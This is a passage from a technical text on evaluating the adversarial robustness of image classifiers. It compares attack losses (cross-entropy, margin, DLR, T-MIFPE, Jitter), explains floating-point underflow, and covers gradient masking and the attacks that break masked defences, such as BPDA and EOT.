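The case for the step of first failure is also weaker than it looks. This measure clearly separates the ordinary model, which usually fails at the first step, from the two robust models. But Durgule presents these results at ε = 0.1 as well, and the accuracies imply that about 85% and 89% of the correctly classified images survive the whole attack on the robust models. The measure also counts the images that never fail, so it partly repeats the robust accuracy. The study used only one dataset and one small architecture. A fair test would compare all three measures at ε = 0.2, where the two robust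 models do differ.

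## The loss function the attack climbs

An attack succeeds when the label changes, but most small changes to the input leave the label the same. The label's gradient is therefore zero, so the attack has to climb a loss instead. Croce and Hein blamed PGD's failures on its step size and on cross-entropy, the loss that engineers also use to train networks.

### The gradient of cross-entropy

In terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss for a class c is

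L(x, c) = −z_c + log Σₘ exp(zₘ)

Differentiating the logarithm gives every class's logit gradient, multiplied by that class's probability:

∇L(x, c) = −∇z_c + Σₘ pₘ∇zₘ

The probabilities add up to 1, so we can write ∇z_c as Σₘ pₘ∇z_c and combine the two sums. The term for m = c cancels, which leaves

∇L(x, c) = Σ pₘ(∇zₘ − ∇z_c), summed over all m ≠ c

Each term has weight pₘ and points in the direction that raises class m's logit relative to class c's. The weights add up to 1 − p_c. On the two-pixel classifier, ∇z₂ − ∇z₁ is (−3, 2) and p₂ is 0.426, which gives the gradient of (−1.28, 0.85) found earlier.

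An untargeted attack raises L(x, y), so its total weight is 1 − p_y, which is close to zero at the start if the model is confident. A targeted attack lowers L(x, t), so its total weight is 1 − p_t, which is close to 1 at the start and shrinks as the attack succeeds. With two classes, the weight depends only on how far class c's logit is ahead of the other class's.

| Lead of class c | p_c | Total weight, 1 − p_c |
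|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

A shrinking gradient slows attacks whose steps are proportional to it, but not attacks that use sign steps. With two classes, cross-entropy rises whenever the correct class's lead over the other falls, so in exact arithmetic PGD with sign steps would take the same path whether it maximized cross-entropy or minimized the lead. If another loss works better with sign steps, the reason must be rounding or the presence of more than two classes.

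### Rounding and underflow

Networks usually run in single precision, where the numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. When the lead is 20, the probability of the leading class is 1 − 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, so the computer rounds it to exactly 1. This rounding happens at any lead above about 17.

Single precision can store numbers far smaller than 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, so the other class's probability isn't rounded to zero. The gradient is therefore nonzero, but it can point the wrong way. If the software computes it as p₂∇z₂ + (p₁ − 1)∇z₁, the second term becomes zero because p₁ rounds to 1, and only the first remains. Multiplying both logits of the two-pixel classifier by 67 changes none of its decisions but raises class 1's lead from 0.3 to about 20. The true gradient still points along (−3, 2), but the rounded one points along ∇z₂, which is (1, 3), so the sign step raises both pixels. A step of 0.1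 increases the lead from 20 to 27, making the model more confident of the correct class.

At still larger leads, the small probability becomes too small to store, which programmers call underflow. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, give the leads at which this happens as 16.6 for 16-bit numbers, 103.3 for 32-bit (single precision) and 744.4 for 64-bit. The whole gradient and its sign are then zero, so the attack doesn't move.

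In single precision, sign steps keep their full length even when gradient entries are well below 10⁻⁸, although rounding may already have changed the steps' direction. Ozbulak and colleagues put the limit much earlier, at entries of about 10⁻⁸, and argue that taking the sign can't help beyond it. But that figure is roughly the spacing of numbers near 1, and the computer can store much smaller ones.

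### A theorem in three regions

The complaint that nobody had explained why some attacks are better came with an attempt at an explanation. Ozbulak and colleagues considered targeted attacks on a class c and divided inputs into three regions, according to the model's confidence:

- **Another class r has a probability of at least 0.9.** The gradient of cross-entropy is ∇z_r − ∇z_c.
- **No class reaches 0.9.** The gradient is a weighted sum of the differences ∇zₘ − ∇z_c, and the weights add up to less than 1.
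- **The target c has a probability of at least 0.9.** The gradient is zero.

The theorem states the first and third results as limits, but the proof derives them by keeping only the largest exponential. They are therefore approximations, and can be rough ones. When the target's probability is 0.9, the exact formula gives a total weight of 0.1, not zero. The weight falls smoothly as that probability rises, with no abrupt change at 0.9.

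The theorem does describe a real difference between losses. Early in a targeted attack, cross-entropy lowers the current class's logit and raises the target's, whereas a loss that uses only the target's logit just raises that logit. Late in the attack, the cross-entropy gradient shrinks, but the logit's gradient doesn't have to. Ozbulak and colleagues use this to explain why the Carlini and Wagner attack, which works with logits, can produce more confident errors.

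Four losses were tested by attacking a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images. The fourth, based on the Carlini and Wagner loss, uses the logits of the target class and its strongest rival. One experiment multiplied every gradient by the same constant, 0.0005, and the other rescaled every step to the same L1 size. The table gives the mean number of iterations before the model returned the target class.

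| Loss | Equal multiplier | Equal L1 size |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 114 | 55 |
| Sign of the cross-entropy gradient | 80 | 116 |
| Target's logit | 134 | 80 |
| Two-class logit loss | 126 | 95 |

Iterative FGSM, which steps along the sign of the gradient, needs the fewest iterations when all attacks use the same step multiplier, but the most when their steps are the same length. With the same multiplier, its steps are much longer than the others because every pixel moves by the full amount. Ozbulak and colleagues therefore conclude that its reputation for speed is a misconception.

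That conclusion depends on measuring the steps in L1. For example, if the objective is linear with gradient g = (3, 1), we can compare a step along g with a sign step.

| Size of both steps | Step along g | Gain | Sign step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 size of 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | 2.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 |
| L∞ size of 1 | (1, 0.33) | 3.33 | (1, 1) | 4 |

The same holds for any gradient g with n entries. When the two steps have equal L1 size, the gains from the gradient step and the sign step are in the ratio of ‖g‖₂²/‖g‖₁ to ‖g‖₁/n, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the gradient step never gains less. When they have equal L∞ size, the ratio is ‖g‖₂²/‖g‖∞ to ‖g‖₁, and the gradient step never gains more. On a linear objective, then, which step is stronger depends on the norm used to compare them. Iterative FGSM has an L∞ budget, for which the dual-norm argument favours the sign step,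 and Ozbulak and colleagues found that its perturbations were much smaller in L∞ than those of the other attacks.

The other three losses all use raw gradients, so comparing them is fairer. Cross-entropy needed 55 iterations and the target's logit needed 80, which fits the theorem. The two-class loss needed 95, which doesn't fit. While class r has nearly all the probability, cross-entropy and the two-class loss both have a gradient close to ∇z_r − ∇z_c, up to sign, so equal steps should take the two attacks along nearly the same path. The gap between 55 and 95 iterations must arise later in the run, when other classes gain probability, or from the separate multipliers that Ozbulak and colleagues put on the two logits.

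They also report that attacks using cross-entropy couldn't raise the target's logit beyond a certain level, even when every step had the same size. In exact arithmetic, rescaling the steps would compensate for the shrinking gradient, so rounding is a likelier cause. Once the target's probability rounds to 1, the gradient term that raises its logit becomes zero.

The Carlini and Wagner attack is slow mostly because it searches for the smallest perturbation. In the same experiment, 250 iterations on one graphics processor took 5.8 seconds with the two-class loss and 5.6 with cross-entropy, so the loss itself adds little time.

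### Several wrong classes

Cross-entropy has another weakness, which appears only with three or more classes. Suppose a single number δ between −1 and 1 describes the perturbation, class 1 is correct, and the logits are

z₁ = 0, z₂ = δ − 0.5, z₃ = −2δ − 3

Class 2 wins once δ passes 0.5. Class 3 could win only if δ fell below −1.5, which the budget doesn't allow, so the attack has to raise δ. Multiplying all three logits by the same positive constant doesn't change any decision, but it changes the gradient of cross-entropy at δ = 0, computed here in single precision.

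| Multiplier | p₂ | p₃ | Gradient | Sign step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.336 | 0.327 | −0.003 | Lowers δ |
| 1 | 0.366 | 0.030 | 0.306 | Raises δ |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

When the logits are very small, the three classes have nearly equal probabilities. Class 3, which the attack can't reach, then has almost as much weight as class 2, and its steeper slope sends the attack in the wrong direction. When the logits are very large, the probabilities of both wrong classes underflow to zero.

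The margin loss avoids both failures here:

margin = maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ − z_y

The gradient of the margin loss is ∇zⱼ − ∇z_y, where j is the strongest wrong class, and the weight is always 1. In the example it raises δ at all three scales. The margin loss is positive exactly when the model is wrong. With three or more classes, no threshold on cross-entropy separates right predictions from wrong ones. If the first class is correct, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give a right prediction with a loss of 0.92, while 0.45, 0.55 and 0 give a wrong prediction with a loss of only 0.80.

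Researchers who have used both losses report modest differences on most models. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) reports that the two usually do equally well and that the margin loss is sometimes slightly better. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019), attacks converged faster with the margin loss and the Adam optimiser than with cross-entropy or plain gradient steps.

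Croce and Hein went further and made the value of the loss independent of scale. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides the margin loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

DLR(x, y) = (maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ is the highest logit and z₍₃₎ the third-highest. Adding a constant to every logit, or multiplying every logit by a positive constant, changes neither DLR nor the model's decision. When the model classifies the input correctly, DLR lies between −1 and 0. Croce and Hein explain that the denominator steers the attack towards points where the top two logits are nearly equal and the third is much lower.

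The targeted version is

(z_t − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎))

The fourth logit is included to keep the attack from losing its gradient. With the original denominator, the loss would stay at exactly −1 as long as the correct class ranked first and the target third.

### Nineteen robust networks

Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) made the broadest comparison of the three losses in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked 19 CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, using 100 steps of Auto-PGD at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The margin loss produced the lowest accuracy on 12 networks, cross-entropy on four and DLR on three.

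Cross-entropy attacks had overestimated the robustness of four of the networks by more than seven percentage points compared with the strongest known attacks. These networks had unusual logits or confidence. The table gives their accuracy under each loss in Schwinn and colleagues' test.

| Network's designers | Unusual feature | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and others | Large logits, high confidence | 19.1% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
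| Jin and Rinard | Logits near zero, low confidence | 52.3% | 47.8% | 21.3% |
| Pang and others | Logits near zero, low confidence | 61.6% | 55.4% | 56.3% |
| Ding and others | High confidence | 50.1% | 51.1% | 51.3% |

On the other 15, replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss did anything from raising accuracy by one point to lowering it by 3.6.

Attacks may fail on networks with very small logits because nearly equal probabilities put too much weight on classes the attack can't reach, as in the three-class example. This is more plausible than the explanation Schwinn and colleagues suggest, which is that the loss hardly changes from one step to the next. Theirs can't be the full explanation, since the length of a sign step doesn't depend on how much the loss changes.

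Scale doesn't explain DLR's 26-point advantage over the margin loss on Jin and Rinard's network either. Multiplying the logits by a positive constant doesn't change the sign of the margin loss's gradient, so sign steps with that loss are the same at any scale. The advantage more likely comes from the third logit, which changes the direction of DLR's gradient. On most networks this change seems to weaken the attack, since the margin loss beat DLR on 16 of the 19.

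*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) similarly found that the margin loss is the most reliable on average, but that no single loss is reliable on every model. It proposes switching losses partway through a run. Combining cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 points on average, and combining it with DLR lowered accuracy by 1.39 points. This makes sense if the losses have different peaks, since an attack stuck on one loss may still be able to climb another.

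### Rescaling the logits at every step

Another remedy is to keep cross-entropy and correct the scale of the logits. Schwinn and colleagues divided the logits by their largest absolute value and multiplied by 10 before applying softmax. On Jin and Rinard's network, this change cut accuracy under attack from 52.3% to 18.3%. Because everything else stayed the same, this is the clearest evidence that the scale of the logits can weaken an attack.

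Yu and colleagues start from an earlier loss called MIFPE, for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors". It is the cross-entropy of rescaled logits:

L(T · z/Δ, y)

Δ is the gap between the two highest logits, and the software treats this gap as a constant when it computes the gradient. With T = 1, the rescaled gap is always 1. In the three-class example, the logits at δ = 0 become 0, −1 and −6 whatever multiplier we started with, and the attack moves in the right direction.

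The inventors of MIFPE chose T = 1 by experiment. Yu and colleagues derive a value instead, by minimising an upper bound on the relative error of the gradient. Before an untargeted attack has succeeded, this means choosing t at every step to maximise

(t/Δ)(1 − p_y)

where p_y is the correct class's probability after rescaling. Once the model is wrong, the total weight no longer fades, and they use a much larger t, limited only by underflow. They call the result T-MIFPE.

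With two classes, the quantity to maximise is proportional to t/(1 + eᵗ). Its maximum is 0.278, at t ≈ 1.28, and at t = 1 it is already 0.269. Choosing t optimally instead of setting t = 1 therefore reduces the error bound by only about 3%.

T-MIFPE's measured gains over MIFPE are correspondingly small. Yu and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD with momentum and a shrinking step size. On 15 CIFAR-10 networks with an L∞ budget, T-MIFPE lowered accuracy by a median of 2.2 points more than cross-entropy did, but it never beat MIFPE by more than about 0.2 points. On two ImageNet networks, MIFPE was very slightly stronger than T-MIFPE, and a rival attack, GAMA-PGD, was stronger than both.

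The largest gain over cross-entropy was on a network trained by a method called neural level sets. The network's accuracy was 79.1% under cross-entropy and 40.1% under T-MIFPE. The plain margin loss also reduced it to 40.1%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 39.8%.

Yu and colleagues attribute these gains to smaller floating-point errors. That may be right for networks with very large logits, but it is doubtful for the rest. Most of the networks that Schwinn and colleagues examined, several of which Yu and colleagues also used, had an average confidence of only about 0.67. Single precision rounds the top probability to 1 only when the largest logit's lead reaches about 17, a confidence above 0.9999999.

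Rescaling also changes the direction of the gradient. Suppose two wrong classes have logits 0.1 and 1 below the correct class. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the nearer class has about 2.5 times the weight of the other in the gradient. Dividing by Δ = 0.1 turns the gaps into 1 and 10, which raises that ratio to about 8,000. The closer the attack gets to the decision boundary, the more the rescaled loss behaves like the margin loss. Running ordinary cross-entropy in double precision would show how much of the gain comes from rounding, but Yu and colleagues don't report this test.

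Some failures remain after rescaling. On one CIFAR-10 network, trained by a method called MMA, accuracy was 47.1% under T-MIFPE and 39.8% under AutoAttack.

### One wrong class at a time

Even the margin loss can send an attack towards the wrong class. In the three-class example, class 3 has a higher logit than class 2 whenever δ is below −0.83. If PGD's random starting point falls in that range, maximizing the margin loss moves it to δ = −1, where the model still predicts class 1. A targeted attack aimed at class 2 succeeds from every starting point.

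Gowal and colleagues turned this into an attack called MultiTargeted. It makes a separate run for each wrong class t, climbing z_t − z_y, and keeps the best result. On a linear model, each of these differences is linear, so gradient steps reach its highest value within the budget from any starting point, provided there are enough of them. The highest margin overall is the largest of these values, because

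max over δ of maxₜ (z_t − z_y) = maxₜ of max over δ (z_t − z_y)

If the model is linear throughout the perturbation budget and the set of allowed inputs is convex, MultiTargeted is therefore guaranteed to find an optimal perturbation with one run per wrong class. By the dual-norm argument, each run could be a single step. PGD with cross-entropy or the margin loss has no such guarantee, because on a linear model those losses are convex and can have several local maxima.

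This theorem is the kind of result that Ozbulak and colleagues found missing eight months later.

Gowal and colleagues generated a million random linear classifiers, each with three classes and a one-dimensional input, to see how often untargeted attacks miss. Untargeted PGD with two random starts found an error in 96.2% of the cases where one existed. When only one wrong class was within reach, the rate fell to 92.4%, while MultiTargeted always succeeded. With more classes, PGD again did worse when fewer of them were within reach. An untargeted loss may therefore be least reliable on robust networks, which most need testing, because they leave few wrong classes within reach.

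Deep networks aren't linear, and Gowal and colleagues constructed cases with a non-convex set of allowed inputs in which ordinary PGD is more likely to succeed. They then compared the two attacks on three robust networks, giving each the same number of gradient computations.

| Network | PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained by Mądry and colleagues | 88.21% | 88.43% |
| CIFAR-10, trained by Mądry and colleagues | 44.51% | 44.05% |
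| CIFAR-10, trained by Zhang and colleagues | 53.70% | 53.07% |

MultiTargeted was stronger on both CIFAR-10 networks and slightly weaker on the MNIST one. Gowal and colleagues attributed this to how close each network is to linear. They computed logit gradients at random points around each image and found that the gradients varied much more in direction on the MNIST network than on robust CIFAR-10 networks. When they trained a smaller MNIST network that was closer to linear, MultiTargeted did better on it. These experiments cover few networks, but they test the theorem's assumption as well as its conclusion.

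The gain can be larger. Uesato and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that had 63.7% accuracy under 20 steps of iterative FGSM. Untargeted PGD with the margin loss, using 200 steps and 20 random starts, lowered this to 61.1%. MultiTargeted lowered it to 56.3%, with the same number of steps and starts for each wrong class. MultiTargeted used nine times as much computation, but that doesn't explain the gap, because untargeted PGD with 1,000 starts of 100 steps, nearly three times MultiTargeted's total, was slightly weaker than with 20 starts of 200 steps.

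Uesato and colleagues also plotted the loss around four images on which only MultiTargeted had succeeded. In a large part of the allowed region, the slope led PGD away from the error, much as it does in the three-class example when δ starts too low.

The choice of loss can change which defence looks best. On ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues compared an adversarially trained ResNet-152 with a version that had extra layers to remove noise. The version with extra layers looked more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted.

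AutoAttack and MALT target only some of the classes, which avoids a separate run for every class. MultiTargeted beat PGD with as few as two target classes on both ImageNet networks just mentioned and on a third.

Schwinn and colleagues tried to reach more classes with less computation by adding random noise to the rescaled probabilities at every step. The noise changes the relative weights of the wrong classes, so the attack sometimes moves towards a class that it otherwise wouldn't. They tried this because they had noticed that untargeted attacks with DLR produce errors mostly within a few pairs of classes. Averaged over their networks, about 243 of every 1,000 cat images were misclassified as dogs, and only eight as cars. This pattern doesn't show that the attacks were missing errors, since dogs may be the nearest class for most cat images.

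Their loss, Jitter, combines this noise with the rescaling described above, and replaces cross-entropy with the Euclidean distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. On Jin and Rinard's network, replacing cross-entropy barely mattered, but adding the noise lowered accuracy from 18.1% to 7.5%. Jitter produced the lowest accuracy on all 19 networks, by a median of about 0.5 points over the best of the other three losses. Schwinn and colleagues tuned the amount of noise for each network, which gave Jitter an advantage because the other losses had nothing to tune. But even with ten times as many steps, DLR was still weaker than Jitter on every network.

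Schwinn and colleagues believe that the noise helps the attack explore. To support this, they followed the straight line from each original image to its adversarial example. The label changed, on average, 63% of the way along the line for Jitter and 42% for cross-entropy. But Jitter also shrinks the perturbation after it finds an error. This leaves the final image closer to the boundary and would produce the same pattern without extra exploration. The accuracy figures are better evidence that the noise works, but they don't show whether an attack with noise finds the same errors as a separate attack on each class, because all the attacks in the comparison were untargeted.

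## Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are useless to an attack even though adversarial examples exist close to the input. For example, rounding and extreme confidence can make the gradient of cross-entropy useless in this way.

A classifier with one pixel shows how this happens. It rounds its input x down to the nearest tenth, written g(x), and the lead of the correct class is

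0.55 − g(x)

At x = 0.42 the lead is 0.15. The lead is a step function of x, and 0.42 lies on a flat step, where the gradient is zero. If PGD starts from the unaltered input, it therefore never moves, whatever its step size. But an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can raise x to 0.6, where the lead is −0.05 and the classifier is wrong.

A robust classifier can also have a small gradient. If the lead were 0.2 − 0.1x, it would fall only from 0.158 to 0.138 over the same budget, and no valid x would make it negative. The gradient is small but accurate, and the attack fails because no adversarial example exists. Rounding can also produce real robustness if the steps are wide compared with the budget. For example, rounding x = 0.42 down to the nearest half gives 0, and still does after x changes by up to 0.05.

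Masking also differs from low curvature. When the loss is nearly linear over the whole budget, the gradient accurately predicts the effect of each perturbation. The staircase's second derivative is zero except at the jumps, so measuring curvature at one point would give zero, but the linear prediction fails as soon as x reaches 0.5. The measure γ would capture the jump because it covers the whole budget, but a gradient-based search for γ can stall on the staircase just as PGD does.

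### Three ways to break a gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied defences whose design necessarily masks gradients. They distinguished shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients, a classification that the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also uses. They found that seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, relied on gradient masking, and they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

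A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, because part of the model isn't differentiable or is numerically unstable. The staircase is an example. Many defences of this type first clean the image with a function g that changes it only slightly, then classify the result. Athalye and colleagues attacked them with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the model unchanged in the forward direction but replaces g with a smooth function when it computes the gradient. The simplest replacement is the identity, which has a slope of 1:

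∇[f(g(x))] ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

On the staircase, this gives the lead a slope of −1. A sign step then raises x from 0.42 to 0.62, where the classifier makes an error. The approximation works because g(x) is always within 0.1 of x. The average slope of g between two points a distance d apart differs from 1 by less than 0.1/d. The approximation is therefore poor within one stair but improves over several stairs.

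The attack has to keep the real g in the forward pass. Otherwise it could stop at x = 0.56, where the smoothed classifier's lead, 0.55 − x, is negative but the real classifier is still right. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing g in both the forward and backward passes made the attack much weaker or useless.

Thermometer encoding adds a step function to a real network. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.031, a network with this encoding had 50% accuracy under the inventors' attack and 0% under BPDA. With adversarial training added, the inventors reported 80% accuracy, but BPDA reduced it to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave 47%, so the encoding had made the network less robust.

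Stochastic gradients come from defences that change the image or the network at random each time it runs. A gradient from one run may point the wrong way for the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over k random draws tᵢ:

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

Suppose a pixel's true gradient is 0.1 and the randomness adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. One draw gives the right sign 63% of the time, the average of ten draws 85% of the time, and the average of 100 almost always. Taking many small steps also averages out some of the noise.

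One defence resizes each image at random and pads it with zeros. Its inventors reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and said that an attack covering many more of the random choices was "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 0% using expectation over transformation (EOT), even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong all ten times it was tested.

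Averaging doesn't help if every gradient is zero. Suppose the staircase classifier adds a random amount between 0 and 0.1 to x before rounding down. The average rounded value is then x, so the average lead is 0.55 − x, which has a slope of −1. But the gradient for each draw is still zero, so their average is too. The EOT formula swaps the order of averaging and differentiation, which isn't valid for functions with jumps. The image quilting defence rebuilds an image from randomly chosen patches of clean images. It is both random and non-differentiable, and Athalye and colleagues needed EOT and BPDA together to break it.

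Vanishing and exploding gradients often come from defences that clean an image by running a network repeatedly. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of all the stages, so a hundred stages with a slope of 0.5 give about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and a hundred with a slope of 2 give about 10³⁰. Athalye and colleagues avoid this problem by changing variables. They look for a function h whose outputs the cleaning procedure g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attack then searches over z using the gradient of f(h(z)), where f is the classifier, and so skips the cleaning loop.

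This remedy works only as well as the equation holds. Defense-GAN replaces each image with a similar one made by an image generator, so in theory an attacker can search among the generator's own images. But the defence finds the replacement only approximately, so it alters even the generator's own images. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, which succeeded on 45% of images, making Defense-GAN the defence they broke only partly. When the gradient vanishes in the softmax instead, changing the loss can be enough.

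### Masking that arises in training

A network can also learn to mask its gradients without anyone intending it. Training on FGSM examples lowers the loss at the corner of the perturbation budget that FGSM reaches. The network may become robust, or its loss may curve so that only that corner is harmless.

For example, suppose the loss rises by 4s(1 − s) along FGSM's path, where s goes from 0 at the original image to 1 at the corner. FGSM jumps to s = 1 and leaves the loss unchanged, whereas PGD with steps of 0.1 reaches s = 0.5 and raises the loss by 1. The collapse that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded fits this pattern, since accuracy jumped under FGSM while it fell to zero under PGD. An attack that takes short steps can still use the gradient on such a network, even though a single long step fails.

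*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes a less obvious failure that can also affect PGD. The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of two parts, one that raises a wrong class's logit and one that lowers the correct class's. If the two parts point in opposite directions, the larger one determines the attack's direction, and the attack may get stuck without finding an adversarial example.

Suppose the perturbation is a single number δ between −1 and 1. The wrong class's logit is 1.3 − 1.5δ. The correct class's logit is 2 − 2δ when δ is between −0.25 and 0.25, and stays constant outside that range, at 2.5 on the left and 1.5 on the right. The margin is the wrong class's logit minus the correct class's. Its slope at δ = 0 is −1.5 + 2 = 0.5, so an attack that follows the margin's gradient raises δ. It gets stuck near 0.25, where the margin has a local maximum of −0.575 and the classifier is still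 right. The classifier makes errors only when δ is below −0.8. An attack that starts by raising only the wrong class's logit lowers δ and reaches those errors.

Unequal gradients are harmless on a linear model, because their sum gives the best direction everywhere. The attack fails here because one logit stops changing within the budget. Random restarts would also find an error in this example, since any starting point below −0.25 leads to one. In an image with thousands of pixels, useful starting points could make up a far smaller share of those within the budget. *Imbalanced Gradients* proposes Margin Decomposition attacks, which exploit the imbalance between the two parts.

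### An advantage on some models only

An average over many models can hide the fact that an attack is better only on models that mask their gradients. Suppose two attacks each break 50% of images on eight ordinary models. On two masking models, the newer attack breaks 90% and the older one 20%. Averaged over all ten models, the newer attack breaks 58% and the older one 44%, but the entire gap comes from the two masking models. Square Attack is a real example. Of the four models that Melis and colleagues tested, it added much to AutoAttack only on the one that masks its gradients. It therefore makes more sense to call an attack stronger on a particular model than stronger in general.

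In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they chose from three leading conferences, even though nearly all the inventors had already tried attacks designed for those defences.

The clearest case of masking is k-Winners-Take-All, a network that keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs survive, so the loss is a series of small plateaus with jumps between them. Its inventors intended this to disrupt gradients, and reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 0.16% by estimating the gradient from an average over 20,000 small random changes to the image at each of 100 attack steps.

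They describe the plan as estimating slopes from finite differences, although the formula they print averages gradients. On a pure staircase only finite differences would work. Comparing the lead at 0.52 and 0.32 gives (0.05 − 0.25)/0.2 = −1, the right slope, while every gradient is zero. The general formula for a loss L smoothed with Gaussian noise is

d/dx E[L(x + σu)] = E[u · L(x + σu)] / σ

where u is a standard Gaussian variable and σ sets how far the attack looks. It uses only values of L, so it holds even if L has jumps.

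This attack would be a poor choice for most models because it needs at least two million evaluations per image. AttackBench's limit of 2,000 is too low for even its first step. The attack beats PGD on k-Winners-Take-All because the gradients PGD uses on that defense describe only a tiny region.

Two other defences had logits badly suited to cross-entropy, and both failed against attacks that used a different loss. One network classified images by their distance from fixed class centres, so its highest logit was near 0 and the others were near −200. Cross-entropy attacks reduced its accuracy to 24%, and an attack that moved the image directly towards each wrong centre reduced it to below 0.5%. The other defence, an ensemble based on error-correcting codes, applied exponentials and logarithms that should have cancelled out but made the gradient numerically unstable. Its reported accuracy was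 57%. Tramèr and colleagues removed the redundant operations and switched to a margin loss, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. Targeting each wrong class from five random starts reduced it to below 5%.

Not all thirteen cases involved masking. For five of the defences, Tramèr and colleagues list a different fault: the loss was a poor measure of success, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed. One of these defences detects adversarial examples by adding noise to the image and measuring how the logits change. PGD's examples stood out because the model was unusually confident about them, and the Carlini and Wagner attack's examples stood out because they were unusually close to the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues instead made examples whose logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. When they also added a term to make the examples resist noise, the detector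 caught none of them.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. This supports judging attacks model by model. We can't infer from it how their new attacks would rank on other models, because they built each one for a particular defence.

### Ballots with an unlimited budget

Masking can also occur in a network with no defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six kinds of classifier to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. They trained each kind separately on two greyscale datasets, one with only clear examples and one that also included artificial borderline marks. They then attacked all 12 models with Auto-PGD.

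At an L∞ budget of 255/255, the attacker can turn any image into any other, so every attack should succeed. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss still failed on five of the 12 models, all of them convolutional networks.

| Network | Training data | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCNN | Clear only | 50.0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN | With borderline marks | 50.0% | 0% |
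| VGG-16 | With borderline marks | 45.3% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | Clear only | 100% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | With borderline marks | 64.4% | 0% |

Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss, which is the numerator of Croce and Hein's DLR loss, fixed the attack and reduced accuracy to 0% on all 12 models. The full DLR loss would not work here because its denominator needs a third logit, and these classifiers have only two.

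Mahmood and colleagues traced the failures to rounding. For one marked image, the ResNet-20's logits were 49.2 and −48.6. The computer rounded the correct class's probability to 1 and the other to 0, so the gradient was exactly zero. The gap between the logits, 97.8, is below the underflow limit of 103.3 given by Yu and colleagues, but that limit relies on extremely small numbers that some hardware and software treat as zero. Without those numbers, the limit is about 87.

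In a separate test on the models trained only on clear examples, SimpleCNN's gradient at PGD's first step was zero for all 500 filled bubbles and none of the 500 empty ones, which would explain an accuracy of exactly 50%. ResNet-20's gradient was zero for all 1,000 images, and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy failed on every one.

This comparison of losses is unusually clean because there are only two classes, so in exact arithmetic Auto-PGD would produce the same attack with either loss. Consistent with this, the two losses gave accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of each other at every budget on two of the other classifiers, a support vector machine and a vision transformer called CaiT. The margin loss is far better on the five models in the table only because of rounding errors.

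### Warning signs

The unlimited-budget test works because an attacker who can replace an image with any other can always fool a classifier that uses more than one label. A smaller budget can be almost as revealing. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the classifier must give them all the same label. If there are ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. The inventors of the error-correcting ensemble reported nearly 40% at this budget, and cited the steep fall in accuracy as evidence that their defence wasn't masking gradients. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same figure as a sign of masking.

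True robust accuracy also can't rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget includes every perturbation allowed by a smaller one. On the ResNet-20 trained with borderline marks, accuracy measured with the cross-entropy attack rose from 16.8% at 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255, so the attack must have missed perturbations that cause errors at the larger budget.

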